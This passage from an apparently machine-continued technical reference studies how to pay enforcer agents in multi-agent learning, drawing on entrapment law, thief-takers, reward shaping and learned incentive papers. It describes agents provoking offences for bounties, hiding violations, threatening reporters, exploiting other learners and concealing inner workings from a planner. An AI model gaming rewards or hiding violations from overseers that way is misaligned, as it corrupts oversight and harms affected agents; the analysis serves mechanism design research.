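The berry experiments also do not show whether enforcers would learn to provoke offences. An enforcer might have tried to eat all the other berries so that its neighbours had only taboo ones left, but Köster and colleagues did not test for this. The strategy would have been hard to learn, because the berries were plentiful and the reward would have come long after the enforcer started eating.

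To test directly whether enforcers provoke violations, researchers could make permitted berries scarcer and give enforcers a quick way to remove them or to disguise a taboo berry as a permitted one. They could then train some groups with the usual bounty and others without it. Besides measuring how often targets offend, they would need to replace each trained enforcer with one that could not tamper with berries and see how many violations disappeared, since agents might eat more taboo berries simply because the permitted ones had run out.

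If the enforcers never learned to provoke anyone, the reason might be only that they never happened to try it. Tran and Yu's language models did not learn to start price wars until the researchers forced some into their training, after which they learned readily. Forcing a few provocations into the enforcers' training would show whether the bounty could sustain the behaviour once an enforcer had found it.

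### Asking whether the target would have offended anyway

Modern criminal law has an entrapment defence. American federal courts ask whether government agents induced the crime and, if they did, whether the defendant was already disposed to commit it. Some American states ask instead whether the police used methods likely to tempt a law-abiding person. In England, a judge can halt a prosecution if the state created the crime.

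A human defendant's disposition is hard to establish because nobody can rerun the past without the police officer. Designers of simulated agents can sometimes restore a saved copy of the game from before the enforcer intervened, remove the intervention and run the game many times to estimate *q*₀. With language models, they could delete the enforcer's message from a conversation and see whether the target still gives the forbidden answer.

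The bounty could then depend on the result. If the designer multiplies the net bounty by *q*₀/*q*₁, an enforcer that raises a target's chance of offending from 10% to 50% receives 3 instead of 15. Its expected payment is 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2, the same as if it had left the target alone (0.1 × 0.8 × 15). The enforcer gains nothing by provoking the offence and loses the time it took.

The replay has to start early enough to include anything the enforcer did to set up the offence. An enforcer could spend a hundred steps clearing the permitted berries from an area before its target arrived, and if the replay began at the target's arrival, the shortage would be counted as a natural condition. Estimates from a small number of replays would also be noisy. With 100 replays, an estimate of a 10% chance would typically be off by about 3 percentage points.

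Judging disposition by a target's record is simpler, but each provoked violation then becomes evidence that the agent was disposed to offend, which makes the next provocation easier to excuse. Detectives working for the London magistrates Henry and John Fielding kept records of suspects, including people the courts had not convicted, and sometimes pursued listed people who seemed to fit a victim's description. A reward rule that relied on such a list would give the people on it the least protection.

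Even if the target is excused, an enforcer that keeps its bounty after a finding of entrapment has the same reason to provoke offences. The American entrapment defence generally covers only inducement by government agents, and the thief-takers were private citizens, so a designer would need to apply the rule to anyone who could collect a bounty.

Guilty targets can use the defence too. After the thief-making scandals, defendants at the Old Bailey tried to discredit witnesses by linking them to thief-takers. When an accomplice testified against William Page, a notorious highwayman, Page pointed to the man's long connection with John Fielding, and the jury acquitted Page in 1758. If any claim of provocation were enough to cancel a sanction, learning agents would have a reason to make one whenever they were accused.

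### Refusing to pay an enforcer that created the opportunity

A stricter rule would deny payment whenever the enforcer created the opportunity for the offence, so nobody would have to estimate whether the target would have offended anyway. In the chatbot competition, the verifier would need to see the reporter's messages as well as the target's answer. A reporter that had asked for the forbidden statement would then not be paid for reporting it.

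The rule must also cover anyone who helped the enforcer. The McDaniel gang could supply an accuser, witnesses and a supposed victim, and it worked through an intermediary. If a rule stopped only the provoker from collecting, one agent could tempt the target and another could claim the bounty. The designer would have to trace payments between agents or withhold the bounty from everyone whenever an enforcer caused the offence.

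Under that broader rule, an enforcer could sabotage its rivals by provoking an offence, which would make the resulting violation worthless to them. The rule might also lead honest enforcers to avoid any contact with other agents, because an agent that sells a tool, leaves food unattended or asks an ambiguous question may create an opportunity for an offence without meaning to.

Fines for provocation would have to reflect how rarely investigators discover it. In the calculation above, each attempt earns 2 more than eating a berry, and 40% of attempts lead to a bounty. If an auditor can identify only one in ten of those bounties as the result of provocation, the fine must exceed

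2 / (0.4 × 0.1) = 50

to remove the profit. McDaniel and Berry had already been involved in one thief-making scandal in 1747, seven years before Cox exposed them, which suggests that the risk of punishment was not enough to deter them. According to London Lives, the gang also seems to have avoided the Old Bailey and taken its cases to courts outside London. Enforcers that can choose who checks their claims have a similar opportunity, so the designer should assign the verifier.

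### Separating patrol from payment

An enforcer that earns the same amount whether or not it finds an offence has no financial reason to provoke one. The novelist and magistrate Henry Fielding took a step towards this arrangement in 1749–50, when he assembled the constables and thief-takers later known as the Bow Street Runners and paid them a retainer. He opposed the special £100 rewards and persuaded the government to stop offering them in 1752. From 1753 the government contributed £200 a year to the force, and it doubled this in 1757. The Runners also patrolled some streets and roads, which could prevent crimes that would otherwise have earned someone a reward.

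But Fielding never fully separated the two. His men kept the £40 rewards they earned, and he asked the government to reserve them for the people who made the arrests. The Attorney General refused. McDaniel had apparently worked for Fielding before being dismissed in 1751. A salary reduces an enforcer's need for bounties but doesn't change how much each additional conviction pays.

Removing the bounty can also reduce enforcement. The 1751 Gin Act gave informers no significant financial reason to report unlicensed sellers, and few prosecutions followed. After Parliament abolished the fixed rewards in 1818, highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking fell from 10.5% of Old Bailey trials over the previous ten years to 6.8% over the next ten. The number of these trials rose slightly, but other trials increased faster. Some of the missing prosecutions may have been false or exaggerated, and others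 may have been genuine cases that nobody found worth pursuing without a reward.

A learning agent would respond even more directly to a fixed payment. If it earns 10 points a step whatever it does, it has no reason to patrol, let alone to give up 20 points to impose a sanction. The designer has to reward the patrol itself, for example by giving the agent points for visiting certain places and accurately reporting what it sees. A separate program could then impose sanctions, as the Controller does in *Institutional AI*, so that the patrol agent neither loses nor gains points from them.

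The designer could stage harmless test violations at random and reward patrol agents for reporting them, to check that they are paying attention. If the agents earned nothing extra for reporting real offences, they could not increase this reward by provoking them. But the agents would have to be unable to tell tests from real violations, or they would learn to report only the tests. The designer could instead reward agents when violations become rarer, so that provoking an offence would reduce their reward.

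## Paying enforcers for fewer violations instead of for each punishment

An enforcer paid only through bounties earns nothing without violations, so it can profit by provoking them. The alternative is to pay enforcers when other agents behave well. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed a mathematical model of this in *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*. In the model, enforcers' income depends on how cooperative others are, and the researchers asked whether that alone could lead enforcers to punish.

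### A model of overseers

The model has two very large populations, players and overseers, with one overseer for each player. Players are randomly put in groups of *G* for a public goods game, in which each contributes *c* or nothing and the pool is multiplied by *r*. Before the game, each overseer decides whether it will punish its player if the player contributes nothing. Punishing costs the overseer α and the player β. Overseers can't punish players who contribute.

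If *n* players in the group contribute, the payoffs are:

| | Player's payoff | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player contributes, overseer is a punisher | *rcn*/*G* − *c* | *s*PC |
| Player contributes, overseer is not | *rcn*/*G* − *c* | *s*NC |
| Player defects, overseer is a punisher | *rcn*/*G* − β | *s*PD − α |
| Player defects, overseer is not | *rcn*/*G* | *s*ND |

The four *s* terms are "environmental payoffs", which can be any numbers, including negative ones. Only two differences between them affect the result:

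δC = *s*PC − *s*NC and δD = *s*PD − *s*ND.

The first is what an overseer gains from being a punisher when its player cooperates, so there is nobody to punish. The second is what it gains when its player defects, before subtracting the cost α.

Wang and colleagues assume that strategies spread when they earn more than the average, a rule known as the replicator dynamics. Let *x* be the share of players who cooperate, *y* the share of overseers who are punishers, and *L* = *c* − *rc*/*G* what a player loses by contributing. Then

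d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(β*y* − *L*)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)[δC*x* + (δD − α)(1 − *x*)].

Cooperation spreads when the expected fine, β*y*, exceeds *L*. In the five-player game from the start of this reference, a player loses 0.4 by contributing, so with a fine of 1, cooperation spreads once more than 40% of overseers punish. Punishment spreads when the expression in square brackets is positive. Its sign depends mainly on δD − α while most players defect, and on δC once most cooperate.

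| δC | δD | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above α | Everyone cooperates and every overseer is a punisher |
| Zero | Above α | Everyone cooperates, with any share of punishers above *L*/β |
| Positive | Below α | Either full cooperation and punishment or neither, depending on the start |
| Negative | Above α | Cooperation and punishment rise and fall in endless cycles |
| Negative | Below α | Cooperation and punishment both die out |

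In the third row, punishment is worthwhile only where cooperation is already common. If δC = 0.2 and δD − α = −0.2, the boundary between the two outcomes passes through the point where half the players cooperate and a share *L*/β of overseers punish.

The cycles in the fourth row arise because punishers do worse than other overseers when there is nobody to punish. Punishment makes players cooperate, punishers then become rarer, defection returns, and punishing becomes worthwhile again. Full cooperation is never stable without punishers, whatever the payoffs, because a defector would go unpunished.

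### Bounties and outcome pay in the same model

The model can represent several ways of paying enforcers, though the comparisons in this section are this reference's own. A bounty *b* for each punished defector gives δD = *b* and δC = 0. If *b* exceeds α, the second row applies and everyone ends up cooperating. This result favors bounties, but enforcers in the model cannot frame or provoke anyone.

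Now suppose that a punisher also gives up *k* each round to keep watch, whether or not its player defects. Then δC = −*k*, and the bounty produces cycles as long as *b* is greater than α + *k*. Averaged over a cycle, the share of players who defect is

*k* / (*b* − α).

That is 27% in the berry game, where the net bounty is 15 and watching means missing one berry worth 4. Doubling the net bounty would halve it to 13%, but no bounty would bring it to zero, because enforcers stop watching when there are too few offenders for bounties to make up for what they lose by watching. A retainer larger than *k*, paid to every overseer that is ready to punish, would make δC positive and move the system to the first row.

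Pure outcome pay does worse than either. Suppose an overseer receives *h* if its player cooperates and nothing if the player defects, regardless of what the overseer chose. Then *s*PC = *s*NC = *h* and *s*PD = *s*ND = 0, so both δC and δD are zero. Punishers lose α each time they meet a defector but are paid no more than other overseers, so their share falls whenever anyone defects.

Wang and colleagues conclude that environmental feedback alone can lead to punishment, but in their successful cases the environment rewards punishers more than non-punishers, and the model does not explain why it would. Rewarding overseers for living among cooperators doesn't work, because a player responds to the overall share of punishers and not to its own overseer's choice. In a small group that meets repeatedly, one enforcer can change what its neighbours do, so paying enforcers for fewer violations is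 more likely to work there.

Wang and colleagues recommend carefully designing punishment for systems of agents, because even this simple model can tip or cycle. They leave for future work the case where overseers can also punish cooperators.

### Letting the enforcer keep the fine

Economists had been arguing about enforcers' pay since *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed paying them for convictions rather than for a lower crime rate. Under the plan, as described in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974), private people and firms would investigate offences and prosecute offenders. The first to win a conviction would keep the whole fine, and an enforcer that lost a case would pay the defendant's legal expenses.

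The argument for paying enforcers for each punishment is that it prevents bribery. An enforcer on a salary gains little from a conviction, while the offender could lose a lot, so both are better off if the offender pays the enforcer to drop the case. If the enforcer receives the entire fine, it won't accept a bribe smaller than the fine, and the offender has no reason to offer a larger one.

The berry game pays a bounty equal to the target's 35-point loss, as Becker and Stigler wanted, but the enforcer has to give up 20 points to punish. The enforcer would therefore gain by accepting any bribe over 15 points to stay silent, and the offender would gain by paying any bribe under 35. (This calculation is this report's own, and the berry agents cannot pay one another.) Landes and Posner point out that competition between enforcers makes such a bribe less attractive, because paying one enforcer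 does not stop another from bringing the case. Competition helps less if only the first enforcer has the evidence.

Landes and Posner's main objection is that private enforcers would enforce too much. In an invented example, each offence does 100 of harm. Catching offenders uses up resources, while a fine only transfers money, so a government can save resources by catching one offender in ten and fining that one 1,000, which keeps the expected fine at 100. But private enforcers would earn 1,000 per conviction. If catching an offender costs them 200, more enforcers will enter the business until the average cost of a conviction rises to 1,000, and by then they will be catching more than one in ten. The high fine, which was meant to save on enforcement, therefore leads to more of it. Lowering the fine reduces the problem, but in Landes and Posner's model even the best fine for private enforcement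 leaves the chance of being caught too high.

The government could instead pay enforcers less than the offender's fine. That reduces enforcement but reopens the gap in which bribes are possible.

They also found that a single private enforcer would do less than many competing ones. A monopolist considers how deterrence reduces enforcers' future income, whereas a small enforcer ignores this because it has almost no effect on the number of offences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 offences a week if the monopolist catches 20% of offenders and 10 if it catches 60%. It earns 20 bounties a week the first way and 6 the second, so it prefers more crime. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later paper on paid monitors, strengthens this point by arguing that intense monitoring may be unattainable when an enforcer foresees that strong deterrence will cut its revenue. The number of enforcers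 therefore affects whether a bounty leads to too much enforcement or too little.

Landes and Posner were less worried about false and provoked cases. They thought framing an innocent person would usually be a poor investment, since true claims are easier to prove, and that the entrapment defence would make provoked cases unprofitable. The McDaniel gang had tried both kinds of fraud, though courts offered weaker protection then. Landes and Posner also describe an abuse that requires no lie. An enforcer that knows someone is about to commit a crime can wait until the crime is complete, because the penalty will be larger. They suggest that a public enforcer, who isn't paid per conviction, may be more likely to aim for deterrence than for a high number of convictions.

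### What people learn from a punishment that pays

Paying for punishment may also change what a sanction means to the people who see it. Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, tested this in a game in which one player sends another a message that may be dishonest, and a third can punish the sender. Enforcers who could profit from punishing did so whether or not the sender was honest. When people knew this, they stopped treating punishment as a sign of a broken norm, and it lost much of its influence on behaviour. Xiao argues that punishment expresses disapproval as well as changing the payoff from an offence, and that the profit motive undermines its ability to express disapproval.

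Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?*, made it impossible to punish the innocent and got a different result. Each player in their game had 500 points. An enforcer could spend 50 points for a 50% chance of detecting theft. A potential offender saw whether the enforcer had done so and could then take points from a victim, keeping half. A detected thief paid a fine of 250 points, which went either to a charity or to the enforcer.

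More enforcers paid for detection when they would receive the fine than when a charity would. For a given chance of detection, the fine deterred theft at least as well when the enforcer kept it, and perhaps better. Baumann and colleagues suggest that potential thieves may have disliked the inequality that enriching the enforcer would create.

The two experiments used different games, so they are not a controlled comparison. But the difference in their results fits the idea that profit undermines a sanction's meaning most when the enforcer can also profit from punishing innocent people. That supports making the bounty conditional on a reliable label.

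The reward increased enforcement most among people who scored low on a questionnaire about the morality of acts such as drunk driving. An enforcer that cared only about points would do best when the other player stole. It would pay for detection if it thought the chance of theft was above 40%, because the fine would then bring in more than 50 points on average (0.4 × 0.5 × 250, this reference's own calculation).

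### Paying for the signed change

A designer who wants to reward enforcers for fewer violations has to decide exactly which quantity to reward. Rewarding them each time violations fall has a flaw known from training single agents. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards its goal and learned to ride in circles. It collected the reward on the part of the circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the part that led away.

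Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds the following reward when the agent moves from *s* to *s′*:

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to reward one step later. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and *F* is the change in potential. The agent earns points when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses them when it moves back.

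To apply this to enforcement, let the potential be minus the number of violations in the latest period. Suppose there are 5 violations in the first period, 8 in the second and 5 in the third. An enforcer caused the increase, then sanctioned three offenders to bring the number back down. Three payment schemes give it different totals:

| Payment | Change from 5 to 8 | Change from 8 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
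| Net bounty of 15 for each of the three sanctions | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 point for each violation fewer, no charge for increases | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 point for each violation fewer, minus 1 for each more | −3 | 3 | 0 |

An enforcer that repeated this ten times would earn 450 points under the bounty, 30 if the designer paid only for decreases, and none if the designer paid for the signed change. With γ = 0.99, the enforcer would earn about 0.1 under the formula over the three periods, exactly what it would have earned if violations had stayed at 5.

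### Why signed change alone does not create a motive

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the theory to several agents that learn at once. When an agent adds up its discounted shaping rewards over an endless game, the potential of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, which leaves

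total with shaping = total without shaping − Φ(*s*₀),

where *s*₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so shaping raises or lowers the total for all its policies by the same amount. It follows that the game keeps the same Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved a similar result for games in which the agents' interests differ.

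For enforcement, this is as much a drawback as a protection. If leaving punishment to others was an equilibrium without the payment, it remains one with it. Over the whole game, the enforcer gains nothing from the payment by repeatedly returning to the same state or by reducing violations.

A game that ends is different if the designer also rewards the last change. Without discounting, the enforcer's total is then the number of violations at the start minus the number at the end, so it has a reason to reduce violations by the final period, but not sooner. Counts of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 and of 5, 8, 8, 8, 2 both earn 3 points. A designer who cares about the periods in between should instead deduct points for the level of violations, say 1 point per violation in every period. After the first period, the first record then loses 8 points and the second loses 26. Going from 5 to 8 and back to 5 loses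 3 more points than staying at 5, so the enforcer loses points by provoking offences. (These calculations are this report's own.) Deducting points for the level changes the equilibria, which is what the designer wants here.

Paying for signed change is still useful when enforcement is already an equilibrium that learners fail to find. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two agents in a small coordination game. The first agent could choose a safe branch worth 9, or a risky branch worth 10 if both agents then made matching choices and −10 if they didn't. Over 100 runs, ordinary learners settled on the best outcome 72% of the time, and learners given potentials that favoured that outcome reached it every time. When the potentials favoured the mismatch, learners never reached the best outcome and instead settled on the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium.

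The researchers then tried a bonus that was not based on potentials, worth up to 30 points for entering the mismatch state. Agents given this bonus learned to mismatch and take the loss of 10, because the bonus was larger. A bounty can also create a new and worse equilibrium. In the berry game, staged offences would become one if the bounty were above 51.

In the third row of Wang and colleagues' results, full enforcement is stable, but a group that starts with little cooperation drifts away from it. A temporary payment for signed change might steer learning agents to this better equilibrium, but a badly chosen potential could steer them to the worse one. Neither paper tested this combination.

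### Who reduced the violations?

Outcome pay makes it hard for an enforcer to learn which of its actions earned the reward. A bounty arrives right after the sanction, while violations rise and fall for many reasons. Suppose the number of violations per period varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5, and a sanction prevents one violation in the next period. The enforcer would need about 200 periods with the sanction and 200 without it before the average difference was twice its standard error. (The figures are invented and the calculation is this reference's own.)

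Cooperative tasks without punishment have the same difficulty. *Effects of Shaping a Reward on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that play keepaway soccer, in which a team tries to keep the ball, and reports that it is hard to divide the reward fairly according to each player's contribution.

Outcome pay also brings back the second-order free-rider problem. Suppose eight enforcers are each charged 5 points per violation, and any of them can spend 20 points on a sanction that prevents three violations. The sanction saves the group 120 points in charges, but the enforcer that imposes it saves only 15, less than the 20 it spent, so each would rather wait for another to punish. If the designer raises the charge to 7, an enforcer gains 1 point by punishing, but it gains 21 if another enforcer punishes instead.

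Landes and Posner note that free-riding does not arise when the enforcer who catches the offender owns the reward. This gives bounties an advantage over deterrence that a group pays for in common, where free-riding does arise. *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England* examines how private associations that provided deterrence before modern policing tried to attract subscribers despite free-riding.

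A designer could make each enforcer responsible for its own area or set of targets, so that its pay depended less on its colleagues. But an enforcer could then earn more by driving offenders into someone else's area. With simulated agents, the designer could rerun a period without one enforcer's sanctions and pay that enforcer for the difference in violations. This replay, which would also detect provoked offences, would credit each enforcer for its own effect but would require many more simulations.

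### Hiding violations

An enforcer paid for each punishment has an incentive to get every violation recorded, and perhaps some that never happened. If it is paid for a low violation count instead, it has an incentive to keep violations off the record. It can leave offences unreported, threaten the agents that report them, or get a serious act recorded as something harmless.

Bribery also becomes easier. With the berry game's payoffs, an enforcer paid by bounty loses 15 points by ignoring a visible offender, so the offender would have to pay it at least that much. An enforcer charged for each recorded violation saves points by staying silent, so it needs no bribe. The offender escapes punishment and the enforcer's record improves, so neither has a reason to tell anyone. Landes and Posner count blackmail as a kind of private enforcement because the offender pays something for the offence, but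 here the offender pays nothing.

Enforcers paid for fewer violations would have many ways to lower the count by manipulating the detection mechanisms described in earlier sections. They could stop punishing free-riders until Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier learned to classify free-riding as acceptable. On Ye and Steinhardt's platform, an enforcer could threaten those who report violations, as a few agents there threatened competitors.

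Outcome pay can also harm innocent agents. If a sanction temporarily removes its target, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an enforcer paid only for keeping violations low would gain by punishing anyone who might offend later. The designer would have to keep a separate penalty for wrongful sanctions, and would still need a violation label to identify them.

Both incentives to hide violations depend on the enforcer being able to influence the count. The designer can have someone else count violations, or measure the harm directly. In the berry game, for example, the time agents spend poisoned is harder to hide than the number of marked agents enforcers report. But measuring poisoning would not reveal violations of the silly rule, which poison nobody.

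An independent count also makes it possible to combine the two kinds of pay. Suppose an enforcer keeps the net bounty of 15 but pays a charge for every violation, as estimated by an auditor it can't influence. Staying silent about an offence no longer saves it anything, because the charge applies anyway, and punishing the offender still earns it 15. Provoking an offence with an 80% chance of catching the target earns an average of 12 from the bounty, so a charge of 13 makes the provocation unprofitable. (These calculations, and those below, are this reference's own.) A fixed payment could compensate enforcers for offences they had no part in, but their income would still vary with other agents' behaviour, which would slow their learning.

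Under the combined payment, punishing a guilty agent earns the enforcer 15 + 13 = 28 points if it also prevents one further violation, while punishing an innocent agent still loses the enforcer 20. The break-even probability of guilt therefore falls from 57% to 20/48, or about 42%, which gives the enforcer reason to punish some agents that are probably innocent. An additional fine of about 17 points for each wrongful sanction would bring the threshold back to 57%.

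## Paying the other agents to comply: two learned incentive schemes

An enforcer paid to reduce violations still has to change its targets' behavior. A designer can instead pay each target a compliance reward for keeping the rule. No agent then profits from another's loss, and an innocent agent wrongly judged guilty loses a payment instead of being sanctioned. But compliance rewards, unlike bounties, cost more in total as violations become rare. In the two schemes below, a planner or the agents themselves learn how much to pay.

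### What it costs to buy cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the payment has to be. Each of two players gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 more, whatever the other does. A payment of 1.01 for each cooperative act reverses this:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
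|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 1.01 = 4.01 | 0 + 1.01 = 1.01 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

When both cooperate, the payer spends 2.02 a round, and the players' joint reward before payments rises from 2 to 6. The players could fund this themselves through a fixed levy of 1.01 each, which would not affect their choice and would leave each with 3 instead of 1. (These calculations are this reference's own, as are the other worked examples in this section.)

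In some games, an outside party can get players to behave as it wants just by promising payments, and it may never have to pay if they all do so. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study this in *K-Implementation*, where the party can commit to payments but can't change the rules or fine anyone. The table applies the idea to three games used in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018). In all three, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 3.

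| Game | Lone defector / lone cooperator / both defect | Payment needed if the other cooperates | Payment needed if the other defects | Total paid when both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 / 0 / 1 | Over 1 | Over 1 | Over 2 |
| Chicken | 3.5 / 2 / 1 | Over 0.5 | None | Over 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 / 0 / 1 | None | Over 1 | 0 |

In Stag Hunt, a player defects only out of fear that the other player will. A promise to compensate a player who cooperates alone removes that fear, and once both cooperate, the payer owes nothing.

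### A planner that anticipates the next learning step

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor trained a planner to set the payments. After each round, it observes both players' actions and raises or lowers each player's reward by up to 3 points. It is trained to maximise *V*, the players' total reward before these payments.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the planner little to go on, because its payments don't affect *V* directly. They change how the players learn, and only the players' later actions change *V*. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead. Each player *i* has one adjustable number, θᵢ, that sets its probability of cooperating, and it moves θᵢ in whatever direction raises its own reward including payments. If *M*ᵢ is the player's expected payment, the planner changes its own parameters, θₚ, by

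Δθₚ = ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ · ∇ₚ(∂*M*ᵢ/∂θᵢ) · ∂*V*/∂θᵢ.

The ηs are step sizes, and ∇ₚ is the gradient with respect to the planner's parameters. The last factor measures how much the group gains if player *i* cooperates more. The factor before it measures how a change in the payment rule would alter player *i*'s incentive to cooperate. The planner strengthens a payment when the two factors have the same sign.

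In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player loses 1 by cooperating while the pair gains 2. If the planner pays *s* for cooperation, the player's incentive to cooperate is *s* − 1. The planner keeps raising *s* because the group gains from more cooperation, and the player starts to cooperate more once *s* passes 1. A small cost term in the planner's objective discourages unnecessary payments.

The players began with a 25% chance of cooperating and played 4,000 episodes. The researchers then switched the planner off in some runs and let the players continue for another 4,000. The figures show how often both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs:

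| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Mutual cooperation lasted in Stag Hunt because it is an equilibrium there, meaning neither player gains by defecting alone. It collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma, where it is not an equilibrium. It isn't one in Chicken either, so the 53.8% in that game may be a stage in a slower collapse, though results varied widely between runs. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) considers players that eventually do about as well as if they had chosen the best single action throughout. It proves that a payer can steer them to an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action, while the average payment shrinks towards zero. This result covers cooperation in Stag Hunt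 but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

The planner's payments also shrank in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it was because the planner learned to switch from rewarding cooperation to punishing defection once cooperation was common. Punishment cost less because players seldom defected. If players cooperate 99% of the time, a reward of 1.01 for cooperating averages 1.00 per player per round, while a fine of 1.01 for defecting averages 0.01. The scheme therefore ended up relying on the threat of punishment, and a planner that could only give rewards would have had to keep paying them.

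These results depend on the information the planner has. The main experiments gave it exact values and the players' learning gradients. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, though it reached 96.0% in Stag Hunt. The average payment was also at least four times as large in every game. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor acknowledge that agents may have reason to conceal their inner workings from a planner. They suggest inferring the players' policies from their actions, but leave testing this to later work.

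They also tested a planner that could only move rewards from one player to the other. It did almost as well in Chicken, but cooperation fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in Stag Hunt. Redistribution can't make mutual cooperation more attractive to both players at once.

### Agents that learn what to pay one another

A planner needs someone to run it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent its own means of paying the others. Besides its policy, an agent has an incentive function, a neural network that sees the others' actions and decides how much to pay each of them. It can't fine anyone. Training repeats four steps:

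1. The agents play, and each receives its ordinary reward plus any payments from others.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this total.
3. The agents play again with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function according to how much ordinary reward it earned in the new round of play.

This makes the gradient two-level. For one payment parameter η, and one policy parameter θⱼ for each recipient *j*, the effect on the payer's own return *J* is

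d*J*/dη = Σⱼ (dθⱼ/dη) · (d*J*/dθⱼ).

The two factors are the payment's effect on what the recipient learned and the effect of that learning on the payer. The planner in the 2018 scheme used a similar product, but it predicted the learning step instead of waiting for it, and it maximised everyone's reward, whereas a payer here pays only for behaviour that benefits itself.

The payer's full objective is *J* − α*L*, where *L* is the discounted total it gives away. Yang and colleagues found the weight α hard to set. If it is too high, payments fall to zero before any agent has learned what the payments do. If it is zero, agents may make large payments that achieve nothing. They used zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.0001 in their largest game, so payments there reduced the giver's objective very little or not at all. Some of the agents they compared with had an ordinary "give reward" action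 and lost as much reward as they gave, which made the comparison somewhat uneven.

### Results in three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two paying agents learned to cooperate, as the researchers had proved they would under exact gradients. When one paying agent met an ordinary learner, it exploited the learner by paying it to cooperate while breaking the rule itself and defecting. Together they earned about −3 a round, compared with −2 if both had cooperated and −4 if both had defected.

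In the Escape Room game, some agents must lose 1 point to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners never learned to do this. Agents with a "give reward" action succeeded in some runs, while the paying agents came close to the best possible total with both two and three players. A version in which each agent estimated the others' policies also worked, but more slowly.

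A two-player variant had a fixed payer and a fixed lever-puller. The pair's total reward approached the maximum of 9, but the lever-puller averaged less than zero, so it would have done better by staying put. Yang and colleagues explain that once the lever-puller was used to pulling the lever and explored less, the payer no longer had to cover its loss every time. A recipient that learns slowly from its losses can therefore be paid too little to make up for them.

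In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river. One agent specialised in cleaning while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined reward came close to that of agents trained centrally to maximise joint reward. To see what the payer had learned to pay for, the researchers tested it with scripted partners. Earlier in training, it paid much more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it had become easier to cheat because it paid for misses too. It had probably forgotten the difference because its real partner no longer missed.

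### When the right payment changes

A payment that barely exceeds the gain from defecting will fail if that gain is even slightly underestimated. An offer of 1.01, for example, is too small if defecting earns 1.1 more than cooperating instead of the expected 1. And if every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma triples, the necessary payment triples too, although the players still face the same dilemma.

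In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) changed the scale of the rewards during training. Yang and colleagues' method maintained cooperation in a four-player coin-collecting game but lost much of it in three other games. A cap on payments might explain part of the loss. Yang and colleagues let agents pay at most 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, but a tenfold rise in payoffs would require payments of more than 10.

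Altmann and colleagues propose an alternative with no fixed payment. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and both agents adjust their rewards by this difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the outcomes of a lone defector and its victim, so the defector gets 0 and the victim gets 4. Cooperation persisted through the changes in scale, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero.

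The method relies on honest replies. Suppose both players cooperate and earn 3, but one falsely claims to have averaged 0. That player replies with 0 − 3 = −3, which cuts the other player's reward to 0 and raises the false claimant's to 6. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could impose unjustified penalties, but they reason through the problem without testing it.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learned payments work on agents that the payer has not trained with. An outside payer learned the smallest payments that would make its recommended action best for each agent, whatever the other agent did. In a coin-collecting game, payments of just over 30% of the agents' total reward raised that total to the level of fully cooperative agents. New agents trained from scratch under the same payment policy earned nearly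 as much and followed the recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states. A flat subsidy using the same share of reward achieved much less. To allow for errors in the payer's estimates, Ivanov and colleagues propose "nudging", which adds a small extra payment.

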